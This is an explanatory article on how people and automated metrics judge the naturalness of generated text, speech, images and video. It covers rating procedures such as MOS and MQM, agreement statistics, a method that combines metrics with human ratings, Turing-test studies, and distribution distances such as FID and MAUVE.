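# Naturalness of generated text, speech, images and video, and how well automated scores agree with human judgement

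## What people are asked when they judge generated output

Naturalness is how much generated text, speech, images or video seems like something a competent person would say, write or produce, or like a real recording or photograph. It is one of several qualities people judge to assess a generator, the model or system that produced the output. Most generated output has no single correct version, because a question has many good answers and a good reader can speak the same sentence in many ways, so developers ask people, called raters, to score or compare outputs. Because this takes time and money, developers also use automated scores, which are numbers or choices that a program produces to estimate an output's quality. How much to trust those estimates depends first on what question the raters answered.

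A visitor asks a voice assistant when a museum closes on Sundays, and the correct answer is five. One speech generator says "The museum closes at five" with the same pitch and pace throughout. Another sounds like a cheerful person at the ticket desk but says "The museum opens at five." A listener asked which is better has to weigh accuracy against how natural the speech sounds.

### One pair of answers, several winners

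Suppose raters hear two spoken answers about a museum's hours, one flat but correct and the other lively but wrong. The answers tie on intelligibility, which is whether raters can make out the words. The flat answer wins on correctness, provided the raters know the museum's hours. If raters see only a transcript, the answers also tie on fluency, roughly how smoothly the words run, because both sentences are grammatical and easy to read. Most people would presumably say the lively answer sounds more natural. Naturalness is harder to judge than intelligibility. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) points out that a listener mostly either understands speech or does not, while naturalness has no such yes-or-no test and can only be assessed in relative terms.

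Overall preference questions ask raters which output they would choose, for whatever reason, and don't record the reason. Suppose a flat answer gives a museum's hours correctly and a lively one gets them wrong. A rater who has to reach the museum before it closes will choose the flat answer, but one who doesn't know the hours can't notice the error and will probably choose the lively one. People also don't necessarily like whatever sounds natural. In *The Human Takes It All*, a small study with only three voice samples, pleasantness and trustworthiness predicted how much listeners liked a synthetic voice, but naturalness and human-likeness did not.

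Which of two translations is better can also depend on the criterion. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two translations of about equal overall quality, one closer to the formal style of the source and the other more fluent. Three annotators per language pair then compared some 3,200 pairs of Chinese translations on faithfulness to the source, fluency, consistency of style and overall quality. Annotators could declare a tie, and they did so least often on overall quality, the least specific of the four criteria. Gao and colleagues suggest that differences are clearer in an overall judgement because it draws on several aspects at once.

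In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) criticise speech researchers for using "naturalness", "fluency" and "clarity" interchangeably, and they split the naturalness of speech into ten dimensions. Two concern single words (the right sounds, and stress on the right syllable). Four concern the sentence (intonation, emphasis, where the phrases break, and speed). The other four concern the speaker (expressiveness, fitting emotion, a voice that stays the same throughout, and sounds that a human throat could make). The flat museum answer fails on expressiveness and perhaps on intonation. The lively one could pass on all ten, because "opens" is a real word and the voice pronounces it properly. If the generator had garbled "closes" instead, as Bamgbose and colleagues turned "seed" into "seeb" to create test material, the error would have counted against naturalness.

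### What natural means in speech, images and video

Speech researchers use "naturalness" in at least two senses. Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025), in *What is Naturalness?*, separate naturalness as human-likeness from naturalness as appropriateness. A cartoon robot's voice can be appropriate without sounding human. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* draws on a proposal of the first kind, in which a voice is more natural the closer it is to a typical human voice. In practice, researchers often ask listeners one broad question. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) used "How natural does the speech sample sound?" as a combined measure of signal quality, noise and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech), and tested suitability to the context separately.

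Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, measured how the wording of the question affects ratings. They took recordings of 20 Japanese learners of English and 4 American speakers, cleaned up the noise, and made three further versions of each by passing it through speech-processing systems. Then 320 listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. Separate groups judged how natural the speech sounded, how human-like it sounded, how natural it sounded as native speech, or how natural it sounded as non-native speech. Japanese listeners gave the learners' cleaned recordings, all of real human speech, an average of 3.33 for naturalness, 3.65 for human-likeness and 2.78 for naturalness as native speech, so changing a few words in the instructions shifted the average by nearly a point. Native English listeners gave the same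 recordings a lower average of 2.75 when asked about naturalness alone.

The four versions, from cleaned recording to crudest resynthesis, ranked in largely the same order under every wording. The human-likeness question separated them most clearly, and the gaps shrank when the question mentioned native or non-native speech. The choice of wording should therefore matter little for ranking systems, though it may matter more when they are close in quality.

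For images, the main difficulty is separating naturalness from other faults. In *Exploring the Naturalness of AI-Generated Images* (2023), raters gave scores from 1 to 5 for technical quality (such as blur and artifacts), rationality (whether the content makes sense, such as having plausible colours) and overall naturalness. The scoring instructions in *SpatialReward* (2026), which were written for a model rather than for people, limit naturalness to the sense of distance, shadows and lighting, and score artifacts such as distortion, blurred faces and odd body parts separately. A blurred face therefore makes a portrait less natural under the 2023 scheme but may not under the 2026 one. Video also has to be judged on movement, because every frame may look like a photograph while a walking figure's feet slide across the floor.

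### Fluency in fifteen senses

For text, naturalness and fluency overlap. *LingGen* (2024) uses the clause "she took a walk in the park for enjoying the weather" to illustrate a fluency score of 4 out of 5, slightly awkward but free of grammatical errors. The instructions in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) were to consider English natural as long as it is grammatical, so the clause would lose no points there. Under the guidelines of *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), fluent text resembles natural human language and avoids phrasing that might suggest a machine or a non-native speaker wrote it, as "for enjoying" does. The fluency rubric in *MENLO* (2025) also covers logical flow, wordiness and words from the wrong regional variety, such as "lift" for "elevator". *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reports that human annotators in machine translation almost never received a proper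 definition of fluency, and leaves the term out of its own rubric.

For *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) screened 578 papers from the main specialist conferences on language generation between 2000 and 2019, and kept the 165 that reported a human evaluation. These contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 different names. Using the definitions, instructions and rating questions in the papers, Howcroft and colleagues worked out what raters had been judging in each evaluation, and identified what they judged to be 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" stood for 15 different qualities or combinations of qualities, including grammaticality, readability and human-likeness. "Naturalness" stood for 6, one of which was clarity. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations, and left out the question that raters saw for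 311. In 50 cases the question combined two or more qualities, so two raters could follow the same instructions but score a text differently because one cared mostly about grammar and the other about ease of reading.

The figure of 15 is uncertain. When the nine annotators tried a late version of their scheme on ten new papers, working alone, they agreed only slightly better than chance on which quality a paper had evaluated. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12 for all nine and 0.25 for the five who agreed most. They revised the guidelines once more before the final count, but another team might well count 12 or 20. One reason for the low agreement was that the papers themselves did not make clear what they had evaluated.

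The review defines naturalness as how likely a native speaker would be to use the output in the given situation, human-likeness as whether a human could have produced it, and fluency as whether the text flows well. By these definitions, a learner's clumsy sentence is human-like but not natural, and the Japanese listeners' scores of 3.65 and 2.78 reflect a similar distinction. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) calls naturalness under-specified and notes that speech papers often report "naturalness" when the question to listeners used different words. This also makes their results hard to compare.

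### Scores, choices and marked errors

Raters most often score outputs one at a time. They did so in 207 of the 478 evaluations in the 2020 review, and compared outputs in 72. In speech, the usual scale runs from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average of the raters' scores is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Raters might give the flat museum answer a 3 and the lively one a 4, but these scores don't record why. Cooper and colleagues also warn that MOS values from separate listening tests cannot be compared meaningfully, because each test has its own contextual biases.

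Asking raters to choose between two outputs can reveal differences too small to show up on a five-point scale. But the choice records only which output they preferred, so a rater who finds one output slightly better gives the same response as a rater who finds it far better.

Raters can also mark errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme for translation, experts mark each faulty stretch of text and label the error's type and severity. The score is a weighted sum of these errors. This format would probably reverse the result for the museum answers. The lively answer has one serious error, on "opens", while the flat answer may have none, because no particular word makes it flat.

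Raters' scores can also depend on what they have already seen. In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), raters judged fluency before seeing the reference (a human-made output for comparison), so it could not influence their fluency scores. They then judged whether the text's meaning matched the reference.

### Automated scores and two measures of agreement

A metric is an automated score for evaluating generators. Some metrics compare the output with a reference. Others need no reference and usually work from the output and its context, such as the sentence to translate (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*). A reward model, usually trained on human preferences, produces a score that developers use to train a generator or select among its outputs. A judge model is a general language or multimodal model that follows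 written instructions to score or compare outputs. These categories overlap. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that metrics and reward models do much the same job, though metrics tend to be narrower, and that the two research communities seldom cite each other.

The loose terminology has carried over to automated evaluation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on language generation from 2020 to 2025. By 2025, judge models appeared in 46% of papers and human evaluation in 43%. In a sample of 50 papers that used automatic metrics, only 21 to 36% of metric mentions, depending on the annotator, specified which quality was being measured.

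To check an automated score, researchers compare it with human ratings, most often by pairwise accuracy or by correlation. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the item with the higher automated score is also the one people preferred. Correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose raters and two programs score five spoken answers as follows.

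| Answer | Raters' average | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Five answers make ten pairs. Program X has one pair the wrong way round, answers 1 and 2, so its pairwise accuracy is 90%. Program Y has every pair right and scores 100%. The standard correlation, Pearson's, uses the distances from the average:

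$$r = \frac{\sum (h_i - \bar{h})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum (h_i - \bar{h})^2 \; \sum (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the raters' score for answer $i$, $s_i$ is the program's score, and the bars mark averages. Program X gets 9/√(10 × 10) = 0.90 and program Y gets 40/√(10 × 250) = 0.80. Y is better on pairwise accuracy but worse on correlation, only because of its score of 20. Y does better on a rank correlation such as Spearman's, 1.0 to 0.90, which replaces each score with its rank before doing the same calculation.

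Random guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of about 50% and a correlation of about 0, so 65% accuracy is a much weaker result than a correlation of 0.65. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly, so an accuracy of 65% corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.30.

Ties complicate this further. In tests by Gao and colleagues, one judge model that marks errors agreed with annotators on style in only 3.0% of the English-to-Chinese pairs where people had named a winner, far less often than guessing would. The model probably found no style errors in either translation and called a tie, which counted as a disagreement each time.

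### Where the views part

People who work on evaluation disagree about who or what can measure naturalness. Some treat human ratings as the standard and think automatic scores can help between rounds of rating but cannot replace them. Others define naturalness without reference to opinion, calling an output natural if neither a person nor a program can distinguish it from human work. A third group thinks a model trained on enough human judgements can replace the raters. A fourth would instead give a general model a written criterion to apply, without training it on those judgements.

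There are five points of dispute about how well automated scores agree with human judgement. Raters disagree with one another, which limits how well any score can agree with them, and how high that limit is remains disputed. A score may rank whole generators correctly and still be unreliable on a single output. Agreement in one language, medium or generation of systems may not carry over to another. A score may measure something other than naturalness, such as correctness or a native accent. A score that matches the raters today may stop matching them once developers train a generator to raise it.

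## Human ratings as the standard, automatic scores as an aid

Many speech researchers, and the organisers of the best-known translation evaluations, hold that only people can measure naturalness, because naturalness is how an output seems to people. If most native speakers find a museum assistant's voice robotic and a program gives it 4.8 out of 5, the program is wrong. A single listener can be tired or careless, so evaluators average several people's ratings, but no instrument could show that listeners in general were mistaken about how a voice sounded to them.

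Researchers trust an automated metric because its scores agreed with human ratings on output from earlier generators. A newer generator may make mistakes that no metric developer anticipated. A listener can notice such a mistake without preparation, but a metric may not detect it.

People who hold this view still think ratings need improvement. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, call human evaluation the gold standard for translation but warn that, as systems improve, noise in the ratings could hide the remaining differences between them. The organisers of WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups submit systems for comparison, planned to have people rate every submission except obviously broken ones. They decided not to use automatic scores to drop weak systems or publish preliminary results. The conference also runs a separate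 competition for automatic metrics, so the organisers do see a use for them.

### Listening tests

The main procedure for speech is the MOS test. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* recommends samples several sentences long, so that listeners can hear whether a voice stays natural over time. It also suggests including recordings of real people, which should score 5. If the recordings get only 4.3, a generator at 4.2 may be about as good as the test can show. Real speech can score much lower than 4.3, as the learners' recordings did in the test by Onda and colleagues.

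When one sample is far better than the rest, listeners may give the others similar scores near the bottom of the scale. A variant of the test, the degradation mean opinion score, addresses this by having listeners hear a high-quality reference first and then rate how much worse the sample is.

In a comparative MOS test (CMOS), listeners hear two versions of the same sentence and rate the second against the first, usually from -3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The average shows how strongly listeners prefer one version, which simply asking them to choose between the two would not. But a new generator that scores +0.2 against an old one could still sound far from human, so the test also needs a comparison with a human recording to measure that gap.

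Other tests do use plain choices. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares speech generators for Indian languages, raters heard two anonymous samples in random order and either picked one or answered "both good" or "both bad". The software locked this answer before raters compared the same samples on six narrower qualities, so they could not adjust their overall choice to fit the reasons they gave later.

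To turn such choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each generator a strength $s$ and assumes that the chance of A beating B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

If A beats B three times for every loss, A's strength is about 1.1 higher, because $e^{1.1}$ is about 3. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices together. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* repeated the calculation on 500 random resamples of the choices to get a margin of error for each generator. It ranked one generator above another only if its whole 95% interval was higher than the other's.

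### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers often have raters mark errors using MQM instead. Raters see the source and translation of a whole document on one screen and assign each error a category, such as grammar or mistranslation. An error is major if it significantly changes the meaning, and minor if it is noticeable but does not. If 5 points are deducted for a major error and 1 for a minor one, a sentence with one major mistranslation and two clumsy phrases marked as minor loses 7 points.

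Even experts miss errors. Riley and colleagues asked professional translators to review error marks that they or another translator had already made. On Chinese-to-English translations, raters kept 81% of their own earlier marks unchanged and added 30% as many new ones. When they reviewed someone else's marks, they kept 62% and added 59%. The second pass also raised how often separate raters agreed on which of two English-to-German translations was better, or that the two were equal, from 57% to 66%. This higher agreement suggests that many of the added marks were real errors and not just a matter of taste.

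Raters are also inconsistent in marking a mistake that appears in two translations. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three translators rate each text with one translation on screen and with two side by side. For Chinese-to-English, raters marked the same words in both translations for 27% of shared errors when they saw one translation at a time, and for 68% when they saw two. For English-to-German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

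Agreement between raters improved less, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese-to-English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English-to-German. These values are low even for experts, and they limit how closely any automated score could match a single rater. Song and colleagues also tried a simpler task in which raters chose the better translation without marking errors. It cost about a third less and gave an alpha of 0.24 for both language pairs, but it was worse at picking up subtle differences.

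Error span annotation (ESA) is a cheaper variant of MQM. Raters highlight errors and label them major or minor, but skip the categories and give the overall score themselves, from 0 to 100. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) revised this procedure and tested a side-by-side form. They replaced the free slider with steps of 5 points and described each range of scores in more detail. The score mixes naturalness with accuracy. A translation in the top range (85 to 100) conveys the whole meaning and reads as "perfectly natural", while one between 45 and 60 has awkward phrasing and noticeable inaccuracies.

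In the main test, professional translators rated English-to-Japanese translations of news, social media posts and narrated videos. Nine came from machine translation systems and one from a human translator. The raters saw one to four translations at once. Some translations appeared twice so the researchers could compare a rater's two scores for the same text.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two raters (points) | Average gap between one rater's two scores (points) |
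|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

With three translations on screen, raters took 31% less time per segment (roughly a paragraph) than with one, and their scores were 3 points closer to each other's. Individual raters were no more consistent with themselves, since the change from 9.7 to 10.5 is well within the margin of error. Time per segment fell from 81 to 43 seconds for news and from 100 to 71 for videos, but stayed at about 55 for social media posts.

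The 31% saving is relative to the revised procedure with one translation on screen, not the original ESA. Zouhar and colleagues compared those two in a smaller test with different raters. Raters took longer with the revised version (167 seconds per segment against 151), but they marked more errors (3.5 per segment against 2.8) and their scores differed by less (13.4 points against 15.9). Nobody has directly compared the original ESA with the side-by-side form, which puts three translations on screen, but the two tests together suggest that the side-by-side form is faster and more consistent. WMT planned a side-by-side evaluation for 2026.

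### When the procedure changes the result

One objection to using human ratings as the standard is that they depend on how researchers run the test. Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear, which is called range-equalising bias. For example, a generator might score 4.2 in a test that includes several crude, robotic voices but 3.4 in a test with only the best generators, because listeners would still give some 2s and 3s. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, studied the effect with a series of listening tests, each with fewer and better systems than the last. This bias is one reason MOS values from separate tests are hard to compare.

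Vague instructions add to the problem. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland and colleagues, 2023) surveyed recent speech papers and found that most did not report the scale's labels or the instructions to listeners. It was often unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. The paper also ran several tests on the same samples and found that both the instructions and the scale's step size changed some systems' scores.

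The format of the task can matter too. Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six methods on four language models in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*. Twenty people judged the honesty and comprehensibility (including fluency) of eight short answers about a company web page, two from each model. Five scored the answers from 1 to 5, five marked yes or no for each criterion, five picked the best and worst of four answers, and five chose between two answers at a time. All twenty also gave spoken and written comments, which were the other two methods.

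GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral-7B last under all four judging methods. Luminous Base was second and Llama 2 third when people chose between pairs, but the other three methods reversed their order. That difference could easily be chance, since each method had only five raters, which Popp and colleagues say is too few to compare the models. The choice of answers probably affected the ranking more than the judging method did. Popp and colleagues deliberately picked a good and a bad answer from each model, and GPT-4 won because its bad answer was still decent. Other models had the highest-rated single answers, so GPT-4 would probably have lost if only each model's best answer had counted.

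Popp and colleagues estimated from the spread of the scores that a reliable comparison of the four models would take 32 raters and €169 with 1-to-5 scoring, but 299 raters and €3,673 with choices between pairs. These estimates are rough, since they also rest on five raters per method. The comments may be more useful to anyone designing a test. Raters found it hard to tell readability from fluency, even with written definitions, and some needed a supervisor to explain the task.

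The rating procedure can also change how human work ranks. In the test by Zouhar and colleagues, the professional human translation came fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four together. Only one point separated third place from fifth in the one-at-a-time ratings, so this is weak evidence that the format favours human work. But a claim that machines had overtaken, or nearly overtaken, human translators could depend on how many translations raters saw at once.

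Defenders of human ratings can accept all this and still keep people as the standard, because range-equalising bias distorts absolute scores far more than it distorts the order of systems within one test. Large differences, such as the one between GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, showed up with every method, and Onda and colleagues' ranking of speech systems was largely the same under every wording. Replacing raters with a metric that imitates their ratings would not remove the problem, because the metric would also reflect the wording and scale used to collect those ratings. The objection is strongest for systems that are close in quality, where a change in format could change which one ranks higher. Researchers then need a fixed procedure and more ratings, which cost money.

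### Using a metric to need fewer ratings

Rating can take less time if raters start with error marks from an automatic system. Riley and colleagues showed translators such marks and let them delete, change or add to them. The raters added many, since people marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems did. Their final marks agreed better with carefully reviewed human marks than did those of raters who started from scratch, and the work took 2 to 12% less time. But raters may trust the automatic marks too much. When the researchers planted false error marks, raters left 13% of them in place for Chinese-to-English and 25% for English-to-German, and one rater left 79%.

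Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, keep the raters' work separate and combine it with a metric by calculation. They want to know how much better people would rate system 1 than system 2 on average. Raters score both systems' translations of $L$ source texts. For another $U$ texts there are only metric scores, which cost almost nothing. For text $j$, let $d_j$ be the raters' score for system 1 minus their score for system 2, and let $f_j$ be the same difference in metric scores. The estimate is

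$$\hat{\delta} = \underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} f_j}_{\text{metric's estimate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} \left(d_j - \lambda f_j\right)}_{\text{correction from raters}}$$

The first term is the average metric difference on the unrated texts, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The second is the average amount by which the raters' difference exceeds the weighted metric difference, on the texts that have both. The weight controls how much the metric contributes. At $\lambda = 0$, only the ordinary average of the human ratings remains. The weight also converts between scales, so the metric can run from 0 to 1 while people score from 0 to 100.

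Suppose people would rate system 1 higher by 2 points on average, but the metric is biased and its average difference is 5 points in system 1's favour. With $\lambda = 1$, the first term is near 5 and the second is near 2 - 5 = -3, so the total is near the correct value of 2. In general, the expected values of the two terms are $\lambda E[f]$ and $E[d] - \lambda E[f]$. They sum to $E[d]$, the expected difference in human scores, however biased the metric is.

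The metric's bias cancels only if the rated and unrated texts are random draws from the same collection. If raters rated only short news items and the unrated texts were long speeches, the bias could differ between the two, and the correction would then be wrong.

A good metric makes the estimate more precise. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

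This is the raters' average plus an adjustment for luck in the choice of texts. If system 1 does unusually well on the rated texts according to the metric, the raters' average is probably too favourable to it, and the adjustment lowers the average.

How much this helps depends on the variance of the estimate, which measures how far it would move from one random sample of texts to another. Write $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ for the variances of the two kinds of difference, and $\rho$ for the correlation between them. Their covariance is then $\rho\,\sigma_d\sigma_f$, and

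$$\text{Var}(\hat{\delta}) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{L} - \frac{2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_d\sigma_f}{L} + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{U}\right)$$

The first part is the variance with human ratings alone. The second is the gain from the metric, and the third is the extra noise that it brings in. The best weight balances the last two:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_d}{\sigma_f\,(1 + L/U)}$$

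Putting this weight back into the variance gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\delta}) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{L}\left(1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2\right)$$

With human ratings alone, variance is inversely proportional to the number of rated texts. If automatic scores lower the variance by 20%, an evaluator therefore needs 20% fewer ratings to reach the same precision. With $L$ rated and $U$ unrated texts, the share of ratings saved is $\frac{U}{L+U}\rho^2$, which is roughly the squared correlation when unrated texts far outnumber rated ones.

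For a correlation of 0.6, the saving is 0.6² = 0.36, or 36%. An evaluator who would have needed ratings for 100 texts needs them for only 64. With 200 rated and 800 unrated texts, the fraction is 0.8 and the saving drops to 29%. Because the correlation is squared, a metric with a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. A metric whose scores tend to fall as people's ratings rise can still save some work, because $\lambda$ becomes negative and squaring removes the correlation's sign.

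### Savings on six translation datasets

Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six datasets from the WMT evaluations of 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and about 1,100 to 2,000 source texts. For each metric, they calculated the squared correlation of score differences for every pair of systems, then averaged it over all pairs. They call this average the prediction-powered saving ratio. The table compares the best metric on each dataset with BLEU, an older metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference.

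| Dataset | Metrics tested | Saving with the best metric | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 31 | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 30 | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 31 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 34 | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 35 | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 25 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

The best metrics saved 9 to 19% of the ratings, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, well below 0.6. These are correlations of the differences between two systems' scores on the same text, which are usually lower than correlations of the scores themselves. For Chinese to English, the average correlation over all metrics was 0.17 for differences and 0.34 for scores. One likely reason is that people and metrics both give the two systems lower scores on a hard text, which raises the correlation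 of the scores but cancels out of the differences. Noise in the raters' scores also lowers the correlation, so a small saving does not prove that a metric is poor.

In the same tests, Gao, Sicilia and Shi calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems using only scores from GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model. The intervals were narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the difference calculated from human ratings of the full dataset. When they combined GEMBA scores with human ratings using the formula above, close to 95% of the intervals contained that difference, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

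The method is less reliable with very few ratings, because the evaluator must estimate the best weight from the same small sample. In simulations with 20 rated texts and two equally good systems, the standard significance test wrongly showed a difference between them in up to 12% of trials instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those from randomly flipping the signs of the differences, kept the error rate near 5%. All the real data came from translation, so it is unknown how much a speech or image metric would save.

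Changes to the rating procedure can save more rating effort than today's best metrics do. One such change is to have raters score the same source texts for both systems. If they had scored different texts for each system, the variance with human ratings alone would have been 16 to 181% higher on average, depending on the dataset, and an evaluator would have needed that many more ratings to compensate. Showing three translations at once cut rating time by 31% in the test by Zouhar and colleagues. An evaluator could combine both changes with a metric, although nobody has yet measured how much all three would save together.

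## Naturalness as being indistinguishable from human work

Some researchers call output natural if neither people nor a statistical test can distinguish it from human work. They use this definition because the question "Did a person make this?" has a correct answer. There is no correct rating of naturalness from 1 to 5, which is one reason why the wording of the question and the scale can shift the scores.

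Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, defines an image as realistic if it could plausibly have come from the process that produced the real ones. If a generator produced every possible output exactly as often as people do, no expert listener or future program could do better than guessing when telling its output from human work. Researchers measure the gap between the generated and human distributions with a divergence, and a divergence of zero means perfect realism.

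This definition applies to text, speech, images and video. It also provides an end point, which ratings lack. A voice with a mean opinion score of 4.6 may or may not have room to improve, but if listeners who hear equal numbers of real and generated clips are right only half the time, they have detected no remaining difference between the two.

### Asking people who made it

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave 780 untrained readers five stories, news articles or recipes each and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when human text was mixed with output from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was mixed with output from its successor, GPT-3. Another 1,170 readers first received written advice, practice examples or practice pairs. The practice examples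 helped most, but raised accuracy to only 55%.

GPT-3 met the definition above for English text in 2021, but the readers' explanations cast doubt on whether its writing was natural. Readers mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content, and cited spelling errors as evidence both for a human writer and for a machine. Agreement between readers was close to zero. A result of 50% can mean that the text has no detectable flaws, or that the readers didn't know where to look. Clark and colleagues recommend asking whether a text is useful rather than whether it seems human.

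A live conversation gives judges more chance to probe. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games in which an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person. GPT-4.5, instructed to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, was judged to be the person in 73% of its games, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, in 56%. Without that persona, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was judged to be the person in 23% of its games, so the interrogators could usually spot a weak program.

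With a win rate of 73%, GPT-4.5 was still, strictly speaking, distinguishable from humans, because reversing the interrogators' verdicts would have identified it 73% of the time. The interrogators usually mistook it for the human because it fitted their idea of a human better than the humans did. Similarly, *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) describes an experiment by Porter and Machery in which readers called poems by ChatGPT 3.5 human more often than poems by real poets. The readers also liked the generated poems more, apparently because those poems were easier to follow.

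Mistaken ideas about machines also affected a Finnish test. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to catch ChatGPT 5.2, since Finnish is less common in training data and its spoken form differs greatly from its written one. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. When they went by language, often by treating colloquial Finnish as a human trait, they were wrong more often than right. Overall, they scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is always right. With only 36 games, the 95% interval ran from roughly -0.3 to 0.36, so their true accuracy could be noticeably better than chance.

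Speech has been harder to pass off as human. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgements of recorded conversations. Listeners judged nine speech systems from 2025 to be human 7 to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation almost as well as people did, but had a mechanical rhythm, misplaced stress and a lack of fillers such as "um". Listeners who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, against 64.2% for those who knew it least, so whether a system passes as human could depend on who is listening.

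### Comparing collections by computer

The statistical version replaces the judge with a calculation. A neural network turns each real and each generated image into a list of numbers, called features. The Fréchet distance then compares the two sets of features:

$$FD = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images. The matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ record how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is called the Fréchet inception distance (FID) when the features come from Inception-v3, an image classifier, and the Fréchet audio distance when they come from an audio network. Lower is better for both.

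With only one feature, the formula becomes $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the feature is brightness, and real photographs have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Generated images | Average | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too bright, too little variety | 6 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
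| All with a brightness of 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Half with a brightness of 3, half with 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The second generator gets the worst score, although each of its images has an ordinary brightness. The third gets a perfect score, even though real photographs come in many more than two levels of brightness. The formula cannot pick up this difference because it uses only the average and spread of the features, which describe them fully only if they follow a bell curve.

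Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, built a measure for text that doesn't assume a bell curve. A language model turns human and generated passages into features, and a clustering program sorts all of them into groups, 500 by default. Let $P(j)$ be the share of human passages in group $j$ and $Q(j)$ the share of generated ones. The measure starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

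$$KL(Q|P) = \sum_j Q(j) \log \frac{Q(j)}{P(j)}$$

$KL(Q|P)$ is large when the generator often writes things that people rarely write, and $KL(P|Q)$ is large when people often write things that the generator rarely writes. Suppose half of human passages are jokes and half are stories, but the generator writes only jokes. Then $KL(Q|P)$ is 0.69, while $KL(P|Q)$ is infinite because its formula divides by the generator's share of stories, which is zero.

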